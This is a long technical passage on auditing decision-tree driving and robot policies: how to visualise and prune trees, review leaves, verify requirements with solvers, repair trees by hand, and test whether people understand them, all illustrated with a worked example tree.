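| Node-and-link diagram | Order and levels of tests | Boxes overlap in a standard plot of 255 nodes |
| Flow diagram | Where most of the traffic goes | Usable at 154 nodes, but rare branches almost disappear |
| Icicle plot | Levels and shares together | Leaves with under 0.1% of states are narrower than a pixel on a 1,000-pixel plot |
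| Treemap | Shares, including small ones | Paths are hard to follow at any size |
| Region map | Boundaries between actions | More than two features require slices or averages |

### Rothman's autopilot tree

The 255-node plot in the table comes from Rothman's (2020) textbook *Hands-On Explainable AI (XAI) with Python*. Rothman builds a decision tree for a car that must either stay in the right lane or swerve into the left one, as in the trolley problem, where any choice may kill someone. The tree has two features for each lane, a general safety score and a value that is low when pedestrians may be crossing. Of the 4,000 labeled cases, 70% are for training and 30% for testing.

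In the "standard explanation", the program prints its decisions as a list of zeros and ones, for stay and swerve, along with an accuracy of 1.0. Rothman points out that this does not show whether any of those decisions would kill pedestrians.

With the default settings, Rothman's CART tree had 255 nodes (127 splits and 128 leaves). He then allowed at most two tests on a path and three leaves in the whole tree, and required at least 100 training examples in each leaf. The new tree has five nodes and is easy to read, but its accuracy is 0.748, with 302 errors in 1,200 test cases. It tests only the two pedestrian scores and does not use the general safety of either lane.

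Limiting the depth of the drawing does not change the tree itself. When Rothman restored the default tree and set the plotting function to stop at depth two, the accuracy returned to 1.0 because the full tree still made the decisions. The picture shows at most seven of the 255 nodes. Someone who receives only the picture could easily mistake it for the whole policy, so the drawing should include the number of omitted nodes.

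Unlike an accuracy figure, an inspection of the structure shows which features the tree tests, in what order, and how much performance a simpler tree loses. The printed structure is still incomplete because it identifies features by column number and marks end points as "leaf node" without giving an action or a count.

Some of the tree's size comes from the data. In all ten cases that Rothman prints, the label is "swerve" exactly when the two left-lane scores add up to more than the two right-lane scores. If the other cases follow the same rule, the tree is using many splits to approximate this comparison, because each split can compare only one score with a fixed threshold. If the difference between the sums were a feature, one split would be enough. Under the same assumption about the other cases, the tree's perfect accuracy would mean only that it had recovered the rule behind the labels.

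Those labels also leave out most of the driving problem. Braking is not an option, and no feature contains the car's speed or the distance to a pedestrian. One printed case has scores of 0.41 and 0.11 for the right lane and 0.31 and 0.51 for the left. Both lanes look dangerous, but swerving is still labelled as the correct answer, and a drawing of the tree cannot show that a better action was missing from the options.

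### Measuring size in ADRD

Van den Elzen and van Wijk list four measures of a tree's complexity: the number of nodes (9 in the example tree), the number of leaves (5), the depth (3) and the number of features used (3). The trees that a language model wrote in ADRD show why one measure is not enough.

Zeng and colleagues asked the model for either a conservative or an aggressive driving style on the same four-lane road. The conservative tree was shallower and simpler. They attribute this to the greater risk of accidents when trying to drive fast, which requires more conditions for difficult situations. A small tree may therefore result from cautious driving rather than a better method of writing trees.

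They then kept the aggressive style and varied the traffic density:

| Traffic density | Nodes | Reported branches | Branches in a strict tree | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 49 | 56 | 48 | 10 |
| 1.00 | 61 | 60 | 60 | 12 |
| 1.25 | 65 | 68 | 64 | 34 |

From the middle row to the last, the number of nodes rises by only four, but the depth almost triples. This is weak evidence of a general trend, because there is only one set of figures per density and the language model's output can vary.

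Only the middle row's branch count fits a strict tree, in which every node except the top one has exactly one branch leading into it. A strict tree with 49 nodes would have 48 branches, not 56. Branches that rejoin would explain the surplus. They are natural in Python code, where several conditions can lead to the same fallback, such as slowing down when a lane change is unsafe. Drawing the example tree with one box per action instead of one per leaf would have the same effect, giving it seven nodes but still eight branches.

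The depth of 34 supports this explanation. A strict tree of 65 nodes with two branches per test has only 32 tests, too few for a path of 34. If branches can rejoin, the 68 branches come from 34 tests, which could all lie on one path. An auditor should expand such a diagram into a strict tree before counting leaves or making a rule table, because several paths may end at the same box.

### Pruning

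When a tree is too large to read, a developer can prune it by replacing branches with single leaves. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) tested several pruning methods on trees distilled from neural networks for standard control tasks, none of which involved traffic.

One of their methods is exact. If both leaves below a split contain the same action, the split has no effect, and removing it leaves every decision unchanged. The other methods change the policy, and the example tree shows how:

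- A depth limit replaces everything below a certain level with the most common action there. With a limit of one test, the far branch becomes KEEP SPEED, and the near branch becomes CHANGE LEFT or KEEP SPEED, which are tied. The tree never brakes but still agrees with 70% of the log.
- An impurity limit removes splits from groups in which one action already dominates. The measure is $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of action $k$. It is 0.15 for the group at split 4 and more than 0.46 at the other splits, so leaf 4 disappears first.
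- Pruning by visits removes the nodes that the fewest states reach. Leaf 4 has the lowest count, so it goes first here too.

Without leaf 4, the tree matches 95% of the log, but the car no longer brakes when it is closing at 20 m/s on a vehicle 40 m ahead. Rothman's minimum of 100 examples per leaf would also have ruled out leaf 4, which has 50.

Ringer and Tokic recognise that rarely visited nodes can be crucial. Their visit-based method therefore runs the policy again after each cut and rejects the cut if the average score $R_i$ is below

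$$R_{\min,i} = \min\big(\max(R_{i-1} - \Delta,\ \Phi),\ \Gamma\big).$$

$R_{i-1}$ is the score before the cut, $\Delta$ is the largest loss allowed per step, $\Phi$ is an absolute minimum score, and $\Gamma$ is the original score minus $\Delta$. Suppose the original score is 200, $\Delta$ is 10 and $\Phi$ is 160. The first pruned tree must score at least 190. If it scores 191, the next tree only has to score 181, and the score can fall as low as 160 after several cuts. When a group of cuts fails the check, the program splits the group in half and tries again, to find the nodes that matter.

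This method did best in most of the tasks. In landing a simulated spacecraft, a tree with 1,024 leaves scored 236.5 and a pruned one with 32 leaves scored 206.4. A tree with 116 leaves scored only 137.9, so scores did not fall steadily with tree size, and all these scores varied widely. Limiting the loss in average score also does little to prevent rare accidents. If a collision lowers the score by 1,000 points and pruning causes one in every 10,000 runs, the average falls by 0.1, far less than the allowed loss of 10.

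Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, replace the test runs with a mathematical guarantee. Their tool uses a complete probabilistic model of the task and accepts a smaller tree only if

$$|V^{\text{tree}} - V^{\text{best}}| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $V$ is, for example, the probability of reaching the goal safely from the starting state. In one example, a robot on a slope must reach a repair site without sliding into obstacles. The exact tree has 33 nodes. Leaving out states that the best policy never reaches, among other reductions, cuts it to 21 without any loss. Allowing $\varepsilon = 0.001$ cuts it to five, which amount to "go up, then right, then down".

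The five-node tree summarises the robot's route very well, but it allows a small extra risk of hitting an obstacle. For a car, the same $\varepsilon$ would allow one more failed trip in every 1,000. The guarantee also depends on the model, and building a complete model of road traffic is much harder than modelling a small grid.

If the developer installs a pruned tree, the auditor must repeat the checks on that tree. If the pruned tree serves only as a summary, Ringer and Tokic's record of every cut and its measured effect would help the auditor find where the summary differs from the original tree.

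Nobody has settled which size measure best predicts how easily people understand a tree. Ringer and Tokic count leaves, but they note that a larger tree with clear features may be easier to read than a smaller one with obscure features.

### An overview with details on demand

Splitting the explanation into levels leaves the policy unchanged. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) apply this to a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions chosen by a neural network. Their overview tree sorts situations into safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe. A second tree shows which actions the shield allows in the current type of critical or dangerous situation.

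For a simulated three-lane highway on which the car can change speed, a single tree for the whole shield has 555 nodes. The two-level version has an overview with 57 nodes and second-level trees that average 45.1, so someone asking about one situation reads about 100 nodes. An auditor who must read everything may gain nothing, because 12 or more second-level trees would bring the total above 555. On a two-lane highway at fixed speed, the single tree and the overview both have seven nodes, so the extra level is unnecessary.

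### Value and movement between regions

All these displays show the action in each region, and Bewley and Lawry's TripleTree adds what tends to happen next. It grows a tree from recordings of a policy, choosing splits that make three things more uniform within each region: the action, the change in state between steps, and the value (the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less). Each leaf stores the typical action, the average change in state and the average value.

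In one version of the road task, the vehicle loses 100 points for hitting the wall at either end, and it moves back and forth around the middle. The action map shows where it accelerates in each direction, and the value map also shows the edge of the safe zone, beyond which the expected reward is much lower. In another version, the vehicle accelerates when it is about to hit the wall whatever it does, because speed still earns reward. This behaviour appears on the action map as an isolated patch that could be mistaken for an error.

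TripleTree also records how often the policy moves from one region to another. It counts each visit to a region once, however long the visit lasts. Suppose the 550 logged states in leaf 5 of the example tree come from 50 separate visits, and 15 of those visits end with a move to leaf 1. The probability of that move is then 30%. Dividing by the number of states instead would give 2.7%, and doubling the logging rate would halve that figure. Leaf 5's row in the rule table could show that a visit lasts 11 decisions on average and leads to braking at leaf 1 in 30% of cases.

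In the spacecraft task, Bewley and Lawry used a tree with 450 leaves to find that a high-scoring policy landed better from the left than from the right, although the task is symmetrical. From the right, it took wider curves and sometimes missed the landing zone. This would have been hard to see in a list of actions.

TripleTree is a distilled copy, so its actions may differ from those of the policy it describes. But the developer of a deployed tree can compute the same averages and probabilities for the tree's real leaves, given a time-ordered log and a suitable reward. The averages can hide rare cases. If 149 states in leaf 3 go well and one ends in a collision, the leaf's average value may look acceptable.

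### Comparing many trees

Several different trees can fit the same data almost equally well, so an auditor may ask why the developer chose this one. *Human oriented statistical modeling* (Muehlbacher, 2018) presents TreePOD, which grows many candidate trees with different settings and displays the trade-off between accuracy and other goals, such as interpretability. Experts in the energy sector found it useful for choosing a tree. For a car, the trade-off should include errors in braking situations, because losing leaf 4 would barely change overall accuracy.

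*TimberTrek* (2022) arranges more than a thousand small trees with similar accuracy in one circular overview, according to the tests they share. The user can open individual trees side by side and scale each node's width to its share of the training data. This would help an auditor check whether a low threshold for braking appears in nearly all good trees or only in the one the developer picked.

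Comparing trees automatically requires a measure of distance between them. Sondag and colleagues designed one for random forests that combines the trees' predictions with the ranges in their rules. It ignores the order of the tests, whereas earlier measures based on structure could treat two trees as different merely because the same tests came in another order. Their program groups similar trees and shows which features and rules each group uses.

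Two trees can have different rules and still behave identically. The rebuilt example tree, which tests the closing speed first, divides the braking states into different boxes but drives exactly like the original. A distance based partly on rules can therefore be above zero for two identical policies. To find out whether the cars would drive differently, the auditor has to compare the trees' actions across the whole input space. For two small trees, this means checking every overlap between a leaf of one and a leaf of the other.

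## Checking and repairing the tree leaf by leaf

A rule table lists what the car does in each region, but the auditor still has to judge whether that action suits every input in the region. Logged states are a poor guide because they usually cover only part of the region. As state C showed, leaf 3 of the example tree has no lower limit on the gap ahead. Under this leaf, the car holds its speed even when it is 3 m behind another vehicle and closing at 4 m/s, which leads to a collision in 0.75 seconds.

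### Reviewing each leaf

To find such faults, the auditor needs three things for each leaf: the action, the lower and upper bound on every feature, and the range of values that the log contains. The review then takes five steps:

1. Look for missing bounds. If a feature has no lower or upper limit, set it to the most extreme value that can occur on a road and ask whether the action is still right.
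2. Compare the region with its data, and note any part of it that no logged state comes near.
3. Compare neighbours, meaning leaves whose ranges meet at one threshold and overlap on every other feature. The change of action should make sense along the whole boundary.
4. Look for flicker. Count the logged states that lie within the measurement error of a threshold where the action changes.
5. Check that some real situation can reach the leaf.

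In the example tree, step 1 reveals the fault in leaf 3 and the same omission in leaf 2. If the left lane is free, the car would start a lane change 3 m behind the slower vehicle, although a lane change takes several seconds. Leaf 4 has no upper limit on the gap, so the car brakes for a vehicle 300 m ahead if it is closing at 9 m/s, although a collision is 33 seconds away. Leaf 1 has no upper limit on the closing speed, but this is not a fault, because braking remains the best of the three actions however fast the car is closing.

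A feature can also have no value, for example when a lorry hides the left lane. If the perception software then reports a default of 100 m, leaf 2 sends the car into a lane it can't see. *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022) addresses this problem in OGRIT, the successor to the prediction system GRIT, by pairing every feature that an obstacle can hide with a second feature that records whether the value is missing. A tree may test the value only after checking that it is present. The researchers also proved statements about these trees, such as that hiding a particular feature never makes the prediction more certain.

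Step 2 explains how the fault in leaf 3 arose. Suppose its 150 logged states all have gaps between 12 m and 30 m. CART then had no example that contradicted KEEP SPEED at 3 m, so it extended the action to the edge of the box. The low count in leaf 4 is less informative, because that leaf handles emergencies, which should be rare.

Leaves 1 and 3 are neighbours and contradict each other. They meet at a closing speed of 5 m/s, so at a gap of 3 m the car brakes if the closing speed is 5.1 m/s but keeps its speed if the closing speed is 5.0 m/s. In both cases it is about 0.6 seconds from a collision.

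State C (29 m, 5 m/s, 10 m) lies exactly on that threshold. With a measurement error of 0.5 m/s, about half the readings will be above 5 m/s. If the errors are independent and the car makes ten decisions a second, the action will change about five times a second. Engineers often prevent this with hysteresis, in which the car starts braking above 5 m/s and continues until the closing speed falls below, say, 4 m/s. The previous action then becomes a feature, and the log and the trace must include it.

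All five leaves contain logged states, so the example tree passes step 5. The version with the added time-to-collision split would fail, because no real input could reach its extra BRAKE leaf. Such a leaf has no effect while the sensors work, but a reader may count on protection that it doesn't provide.

### Turning requirements into questions

A person can review five leaves this way, but a larger tree needs a program, and a program needs exact questions. For policies in general, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define a check of a single decision by a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$ and a set of forbidden outputs $\mathcal{Y}$. The policy violates the requirement if

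$$\exists x \in \mathcal{X}:\ \pi(x) \in \mathcal{Y}.$$

Suppose the requirement is that the car must not keep its speed at a gap under 5 m. $\mathcal{X}$ then contains every input with a gap under 5 m, and $\mathcal{Y}$ contains only KEEP SPEED. With $g$ for the gap, $c$ for the closing speed and $l$ for the left-lane gap, leaf 3 produces the question whether any values satisfy

$$(0 \le g < 5) \wedge (g < 30) \wedge (c \le 5) \wedge (l \le 25).$$

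A solver will return a counterexample, such as 3 m, 4 m/s and 10 m. Without the condition $0 \le g$, it might return a negative gap. Leaf 5 also keeps speed but requires a gap of at least 30 m, so it has no solution. If no leaf had a solution, the requirement would hold for every input, including those missing from the log.

A short program can answer this question by comparing ranges. Solvers are more useful when a requirement involves arithmetic or compares two inputs. For example, a requirement might be that the car must brake whenever avoiding a collision requires a deceleration of more than 2 m/s², that is, when $c$ is positive and $c^2/2g > 2$. Leaves 2 and 3 fail because 4 m/s at 3 m requires 2.7 m/s². Leaf 5 passes because its worst case, 8 m/s at 30 m, requires only 1.1 m/s².

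### Checks on GRIT

Brewitt and colleagues used the solver Z3 to check GRIT, whose trees predict where other drivers are heading. They gave each node a variable that is true if the input reaches that node. The variable for the top node is always true, and the variable for a "yes" branch is true if the input reaches the split above it and passes the test. The leaf that the input reaches gives the likelihood of a goal. To prove a statement, they asked Z3 for an input that makes it false. If no such input exists, the statement is true. Checking took an average of 65.2 milliseconds per tree.

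They tested two statements on all 47 trees. The first is that being in the correct lane for a goal never makes that goal less likely if all other features stay the same. It held for 43 trees. The second concerns a vehicle that has stopped with nothing stationary in front of it. If the stopped vehicle would have to cross an oncoming vehicle's lane to reach a goal, that goal should be at least as likely as it would be without the oncoming vehicle. This held for 44 trees. Both statements compare two inputs, so they extend the comparison of neighbours to the whole tree.

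The researchers inspected counterexamples to the first statement and found the predictions reasonable. In one case, a slow vehicle in the wrong lane for a turn may have slowed down to turn. The tree also failed to meet the expectation that a prediction should become more certain as a vehicle nears its goal. The researchers concluded that this expectation was wrong, because a vehicle that seems about to turn but never changes lane should become harder to predict.

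These explanations are plausible, but almost any failed check can be explained away afterwards. In an audit, whoever set the requirement should have to approve any change to it.

Some counterexamples may also be physically impossible. In the earlier case, where the trees expected a vehicle in the straight-ahead lane to turn left, the vehicle had a speed of 0 and an acceleration of −1. A stationary vehicle can't slow down, although it could be starting to reverse. The auditor should check whether a counterexample can occur before asking for a repair.

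A proof may also cover less than its description suggests. The sentence about oncoming traffic mentions no distance, but the formula compares an oncoming vehicle exactly 20 m away with no oncoming vehicle, which is represented by a value of 100. The 44 proofs therefore do not cover an oncoming vehicle 15 m or 30 m away. The printed formula for one of the lane statements has the two goals swapped. An auditor should read the formulas as well as the sentences.

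These proofs concern likelihoods rather than actions, because GRIT does not control the car. A proof about a driving policy would have the same form, with an action in place of the likelihood.

### What ICCT's robustness check covers

A requirement covers a whole set of inputs. A robustness check starts from one input and computes how far it must move before the output changes. For ICCTs, the trees trained directly for continuous control, Paleja and colleagues adapt a method from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*. For each feature $t$, let $\epsilon_t$ be the distance by which the input lies outside a leaf's box. All the features can move at once, so the largest of these distances determines how far away the leaf is. The result is the distance to the closest leaf $i$ with a different action:

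$$r^* = \min_{i}\ \max_{t}\ \epsilon_t(x, B_i)$$

In state A (20 m, 9 m/s, 40 m), leaf 2 is 4 m/s away. Reaching leaf 5 requires changing the gap by 10 m and the closing speed by 1 m/s, so its distance is 10. The result for state A is the smaller distance, 4, compared with 1 for state B and 0 for state C. These distances mix metres with metres per second, so the auditor should divide each feature by its measurement error before calculating them.

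The formula that Paleja and colleagues print takes the smallest distance over the features instead of the largest. For state A it gives 0, because the gap of 20 m already lies within leaf 2's range. An auditor who programs the check should use the version from Chen and colleagues.

ICCTs can have formulas in their leaves, so Paleja and colleagues also ask what range of outputs a range of inputs can produce. If each feature has a lower and an upper bound, a weighted sum is largest when features with positive weights are at their upper bounds and those with negative weights are at their lower bounds. For example, if a leaf sets the acceleration to 0.1 times the gap minus 0.5 times the closing speed, then for gaps from 0 to 5 m and closing speeds from −2 to 5 m/s, the acceleration lies between −2.5 and 1.5 m/s². Without an upper bound on the gap, the acceleration would have no upper bound either.

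As an example of a useful requirement, the researchers suggest that acceleration should never exceed 5 m/s² when a person is within 5 m. This limit is far too weak, because a car accelerating from a standstill at 4.9 m/s² covers 5 m in 1.4 seconds. A policy could therefore meet the requirement and still hit the person.

The check is fast only for single trees. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) states that the problem is NP-complete for models in which many trees vote, and *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that verification time grew exponentially with model size. For a 200-tree model that classifies handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues needed 12.6 seconds per image to compute a guaranteed lower limit on the distance, while an exact method needed about ten minutes.

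A large distance shows that the action is stable, but the action can still be wrong. With a gap of 3 m, a closing speed of 2 m/s and a left-lane gap of 5 m, the example car keeps its speed and collides 1.5 seconds later. The closing speed would have to rise by more than 3 m/s to change the action, a larger margin than in state B, where the car correctly brakes.

The check also does not model how the car and the traffic move. Marzari and colleagues point out that, in general, checks of single decisions cannot be used to reason about the closed loop.

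### Editing the example tree

An engineer can repair a tree by hand without retraining it. The obvious repair for leaf 3 is to replace it with a split that makes the car brake if the gap is under 15 m and keep its speed otherwise. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the highest that leaf 3 allows, the car needs to brake at only 0.8 m/s² to stop the approach within 15 m.

After this edit, no input with a gap under 5 m leads to KEEP SPEED, so the tree meets the first requirement. Leaf 2 is still faulty. With a gap of 3 m, a closing speed of 4 m/s and a left-lane gap of 40 m, the car changes lane instead of braking. The question didn't reveal this fault because it tested only for KEEP SPEED.

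The engineer could instead put the new test above split 3, so that it applies to leaves 2 and 3 together. The tree has six leaves in either case.

| Is there an input with... | Original tree | Leaf 3 edited | Test above split 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a gap under 5 m and KEEP SPEED? | Yes, leaf 3 | No | No |
| a gap under 5 m and any action except BRAKE? | Yes, leaves 2 and 3 | Yes, leaf 2 | No |
| a required deceleration over 2 m/s² and any action except BRAKE? | Yes, leaves 2 and 3 | Yes, leaf 2 | No |
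| BRAKE while the vehicle ahead is pulling away? | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows a fault that the original tree didn't have. If the left lane has no room and the vehicle 14 m ahead is pulling away at 3 m/s, the edited tree brakes. The tree has no action for speeding up, so it can't regain the lost speed.

Braking only at closing speeds of zero or more would correct the last row but change the answer in the first row back to "yes", for example at a gap of 4 m and a closing speed of −1 m/s. When the left lane is full, the car can only brake or keep its speed, so no edit to the tree can satisfy both requirements. Somebody has to change one of the requirements, for instance by limiting the first to closing speeds of zero or more.

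The log gives another reason to doubt the 15 m threshold. Suppose ten of the logged states in leaf 3 have gaps between 12 m and 15 m. The skilled drivers kept their speed in all ten, but the edited tree brakes. A 15 m gap is three seconds of driving at 5 m/s and half a second at 30 m/s. The tree doesn't use the car's own speed as a feature, so no single threshold can suit both cases. Adding that feature would be a better repair.

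### Edits to robot policies

Roth, Liang and Manocha (2021), in *XAI-N*, edited trees that steer a wheeled robot around obstacles and people. They trained a neural network, distilled it into a tree with a variant of VIPER and then corrected three kinds of behaviour. The policy chooses among six actions using 213 features, 210 of which record which cells around the robot were occupied at the current and two previous time steps.

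The first fault was freezing, in which the robot stops in front of a stationary obstacle and never moves again. The program looks for leaves that contain the stop action and whose bounds allow for stationary obstacles. It replaces "stop" with a rotation away from the side with more obstacles. This search doesn't require running the robot, but if a leaf covers both stationary and moving obstacles, the robot will now also rotate when it should wait. A car can't rotate on the spot, so a road vehicle would need a different repair.

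A robot oscillates when it repeatedly turns towards an obstacle and away from it. To correct this, the researchers ran the policy in simulation for 20 episodes and recorded which leaves were active during oscillation. The program can split such a leaf to separate the oscillating states from the others, but in the reported test it gave all the recorded leaves slower actions instead. The third repair stopped a simulated robot from blocking the person it was following.

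Roth, Liang and colleagues (2022) extended this work in *MSVIPER*. They drew the tree's training data from several scenarios. In one indoor task, the resulting tree had 411 nodes instead of 2,651 and achieved a higher reward. They also edited thresholds, for example to reduce vibration on rough ground.

| Paper and fault | Nodes changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| XAI-N, freezing | 30 of 621 | 28% | 0% |
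| XAI-N, oscillation | 11 | 95% | 6% |
| XAI-N, blocking a person | 381 of 1,559 | 0.7% | 0% |
| MSVIPER, freezing | 12 of 319 | 100% | 5% |
| MSVIPER, oscillation | 11 of 1,429 | 96% | 6% |
| MSVIPER, outdoor vibration | 1 of 17 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| MSVIPER, outdoor oscillation | 2 of 17 | 0.092 | 0.076 |

The indoor gains are large for so few changes, but the outdoor gains are modest. The two indoor oscillation results are so similar that they may not be independent evidence.

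The edits also had effects that the table doesn't show. In XAI-N, the network never crashed, but the tree distilled from it crashed in 67% of runs. After the oscillation repair, the tree crashed in only 4%, perhaps because the robot moved more slowly. The blocking repair lengthened the average path from 9.45 to 17.3. The researchers accept this as a trade-off for not obstructing people, but anyone who measured only blocking would have missed it.

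MSVIPER includes a score for how efficient an edit is. With $M_1$ and $M_2$ for the fault rate before and after, and $N_+$ for the number of nodes added, removed or changed, it is

$$e_O = \frac{|M_2 - M_1| / M_1}{N_+}.$$

For freezing, the score is 0.95 divided by 12, or 0.079. The score favours small edits, which are easier to review, but the number of nodes is a poor measure of how much the driving changes. A new action in leaf 5 of the example tree would affect 55% of the logged states, while one in leaf 4 would affect only 5%. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, an edit that makes the fault worse also gets a positive score.

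### Editing trees as programs

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, which distils a neural network into a tree and writes the tree as nested if-else statements in Python. The tree's splits can also test the difference between two features, such as the positions of two objects. The researchers tested it on several tasks, including Atari video games. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the networks in six of eight games.

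In the game Seaquest, the player is meant to rescue divers, but the reward that trained the network came from shooting enemies. The researchers added one line at the start of the program to send the submarine up whenever a test for a diver is true. The share of games with at least one rescue rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. Because the new line comes before all the other tests, it overrides them, including any that avoid enemies.

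The edit to the Pong program corrected a fault that ordinary testing would probably have missed. One of the program's six tests used the opponent's vertical position instead of the ball's. The two are 99.9% correlated in normal play, so the mistake did no harm there. When the researchers changed the game so that the opponent stood still after returning the ball, the original program's performance dropped. Replacing the opponent's position with the ball's prevented the drop and left performance in the normal game unchanged. A driving tree could have the same fault if it tested the speed of the next lane instead of the speed of the vehicle ahead.

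In Tennis, a single program of up to 64 nodes could not match the network. The researchers distilled a separate 32-node program for each side of the net and added a test at the top to choose between them. The combination did better than a single program of 32 or 64 nodes.

### Checking again after every edit

Editing one leaf doesn't change the boxes of the others, so rechecking the new leaves is enough for a question about a single input, but not for one that compares two inputs. After the edit to leaf 3, for example, a car 3 m behind a slower vehicle brakes if the left-lane gap is 25 m and changes lane if it is 26 m. Leaf 2 hasn't changed, but its action now conflicts with that of the neighbouring leaf.

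Edits higher in the tree affect more than one leaf. Suppose an engineer raises the threshold of split 1 from 30 m to 40 m so that the car brakes earlier. At gaps between 30 m and 40 m, the car now brakes at closing speeds between 5 and 8 m/s, as intended. But at lower closing speeds, it now changes lane whenever the left lane is free, where it used to keep its speed.

Solver checks take milliseconds per tree, so the auditor has little reason to skip any of them. After each edit, the engineer should rerun every question, including those the old tree passed, and repeat the five-step review for every leaf. The engineer should also compare both versions on the log, as with a retrained tree. If an action changed outside the intended region, the edit did more than planned.

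You can't tell from the old log which new situations the car will get into, because each changed action alters the inputs that follow. The counts for untouched leaves may also change, so even a small edit requires checking whole drives again. A retrained tree needs a new check too. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) retrains trees on the counterexamples that a verifier finds, and verifies each new tree before accepting it.

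## Testing whether people understand the tree

The leaf-by-leaf review works only if the reviewer reads the tree correctly. Researchers test this by describing a situation and asking people what the car will do next, measuring how long people take, planting a fault and seeing who finds it, or asking people how well they think they understand the tree.

Finding faults is the task closest to an auditor's job. Predicting the tree's decisions matters too, because someone who misreads the tree can't judge it. At a gap of 35 m and a closing speed of 6 m/s, the car in the example keeps its speed, but a reader who remembers only the 5 m/s threshold will expect it to brake. However, a correct prediction doesn't show that the reader would notice a fault. A reader can follow three tests to KEEP SPEED in state C without considering that the same leaf also covers a gap of 3 m.

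At two minutes per leaf, the example tree takes ten minutes to audit and a tree with 200 leaves takes almost seven hours. It's worth recording how well auditors feel they understand the tree next to their answers, because an auditor who is confident and wrong is unlikely to check again. That feeling isn't evidence about the tree itself.

### Predicting a simulated car

*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) compared four ways of presenting the same policy rules for a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Each of the 231 online participants saw one: a tree diagram, a text generated from a template, a modified text with indentation and simpler wording, or a program made of if-else statements.

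The tree had seven splits and eight leaves, only slightly more than the example tree. It came from a collection of policies that people wrote by filling in a diagram with 15 boxes. Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues limited the size to reduce the mental effort of writing a tree (*Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, 2022). That paper and a 2023 preprint, *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, report on the same 231 people, so all three papers count as one study.

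Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then watched four eight-second clips, chose what the car would do next from five options and rated their confidence. Afterwards they answered the same four questions again with the explanation. The researchers combined answers and confidence into a score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{a,i}\,\delta_{a,i} - \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{b,i}\,\delta_{b,i}$$

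Here $\delta$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, $c$ is the confidence from 0.2 to 1, and $b$ and $a$ stand for before and after the explanation. Replacing a fully confident wrong answer with a fully confident correct one adds 2 points.

People got about 1.26 more of the four questions right with the tree than with the modified text (standard error 0.37), and 1.14 more than with the basic text (standard error 0.35). These figures are adjusted for how well each person did without an explanation. On the combined score, people scored 2.52 points higher with the tree than with the modified text, and 1.41 points higher with the program than with the modified text. These are large differences for a study of this kind.

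The results depended on programming experience, and only 46 participants reported any experience of computer science. For people with little experience, the modified text gained 2.16 points relative to the tree and 1.44 relative to the program. The paper doesn't make clear whether the text scored higher than the tree for this group. If 2.16 is an adjustment to the tree's lead of 2.52, as is usual in this kind of regression, the tree's lead was only about 0.4 points. The case for showing people the tree is therefore stronger for a technical audit team than for the public.

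Participants nevertheless rated the modified text as more useful than the tree or the program. The estimated differences are 29.1 and 47.6 on a mathematically transformed scale, so they don't correspond to points on the questionnaire. The tree and both texts scored significantly higher than the program on ease of use. Participants thus preferred the text to the tree for how useful they thought it would be, and the people who gave those ratings had predicted the car's behavior less well.

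The researchers also varied the opening video, which showed the car reaching a finish line in half the conditions and crashing in the other half. The same policy drove the car in both. People who saw the crash viewed the system less favourably, with an estimated difference of 12.0 on another transformed scale, but seeing it had no significant effect on their prediction scores. This suggests that an investigator who has just watched footage of a collision can still read the system's tree, though they may dislike the system more.

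### Calculating an output by hand

Paleja and colleagues gave 34 people a more mechanical task, which was to work out a policy's output from a set of input values. Participants did this for a neural network and for an ICCT, a tree trained directly for driving. They saw the ICCT both as a diagram and as text with one paragraph per leaf. Each person worked through the diagram, the text and the neural network three times each, calculating two outputs each time.

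In a driving task based on Interstate 94 in Michigan, people calculated the tree's output more accurately than the network's (p < 0.05). They also worked faster with the tree and the paragraphs than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable (p < 0.001). The tree and the paragraphs did not differ significantly in accuracy, time or ratings. However, each of the 34 participants saw only one of two driving tasks, so the Interstate 94 results come from only part of the group and could easily have missed a moderate difference between the tree and the paragraphs.

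People didn't improve with practice. They were fastest and most accurate on their first attempt, perhaps because they got tired later or because the first questions involved fewer cars. Adding a picture of the traffic didn't help significantly either.

The tree was almost certain to do better than the network in this comparison. The smallest network that Paleja and colleagues trained for this road has 46 adjustable numbers, and calculating its output by hand uses nearly all of them. A tree with four leaves needs two comparisons and a short formula for each output. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), people also worked faster from a tree or a list of rules than from a network. That experiment had about 15 participants, judging by its statistics.

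Both experiments mainly measure how much arithmetic a model requires. Nobody would audit a network this way, because a computer can calculate the output instantly and a person who multiplies every weight correctly may still not know when the car brakes. The result does show that people can follow a trace through a small tree, which an incident investigator has to do. The comparison with the paragraphs is more useful for choosing how to present a tree. It doesn't necessarily contradict Tambwekar and Gombolay, whose participants had to judge the situation from a video instead of being given the numbers.

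### Spotting wrong advice

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether people notice errors. Thirty people, mostly university students, directed a simulated self-driving car through a seven-by-seven grid of city streets with hidden roadblocks. At each junction, an assistant suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, a decision tree with the relevant path highlighted, or a feature map (a camera image with the important areas coloured). After two practice drives, each person completed three drives with each form of explanation.

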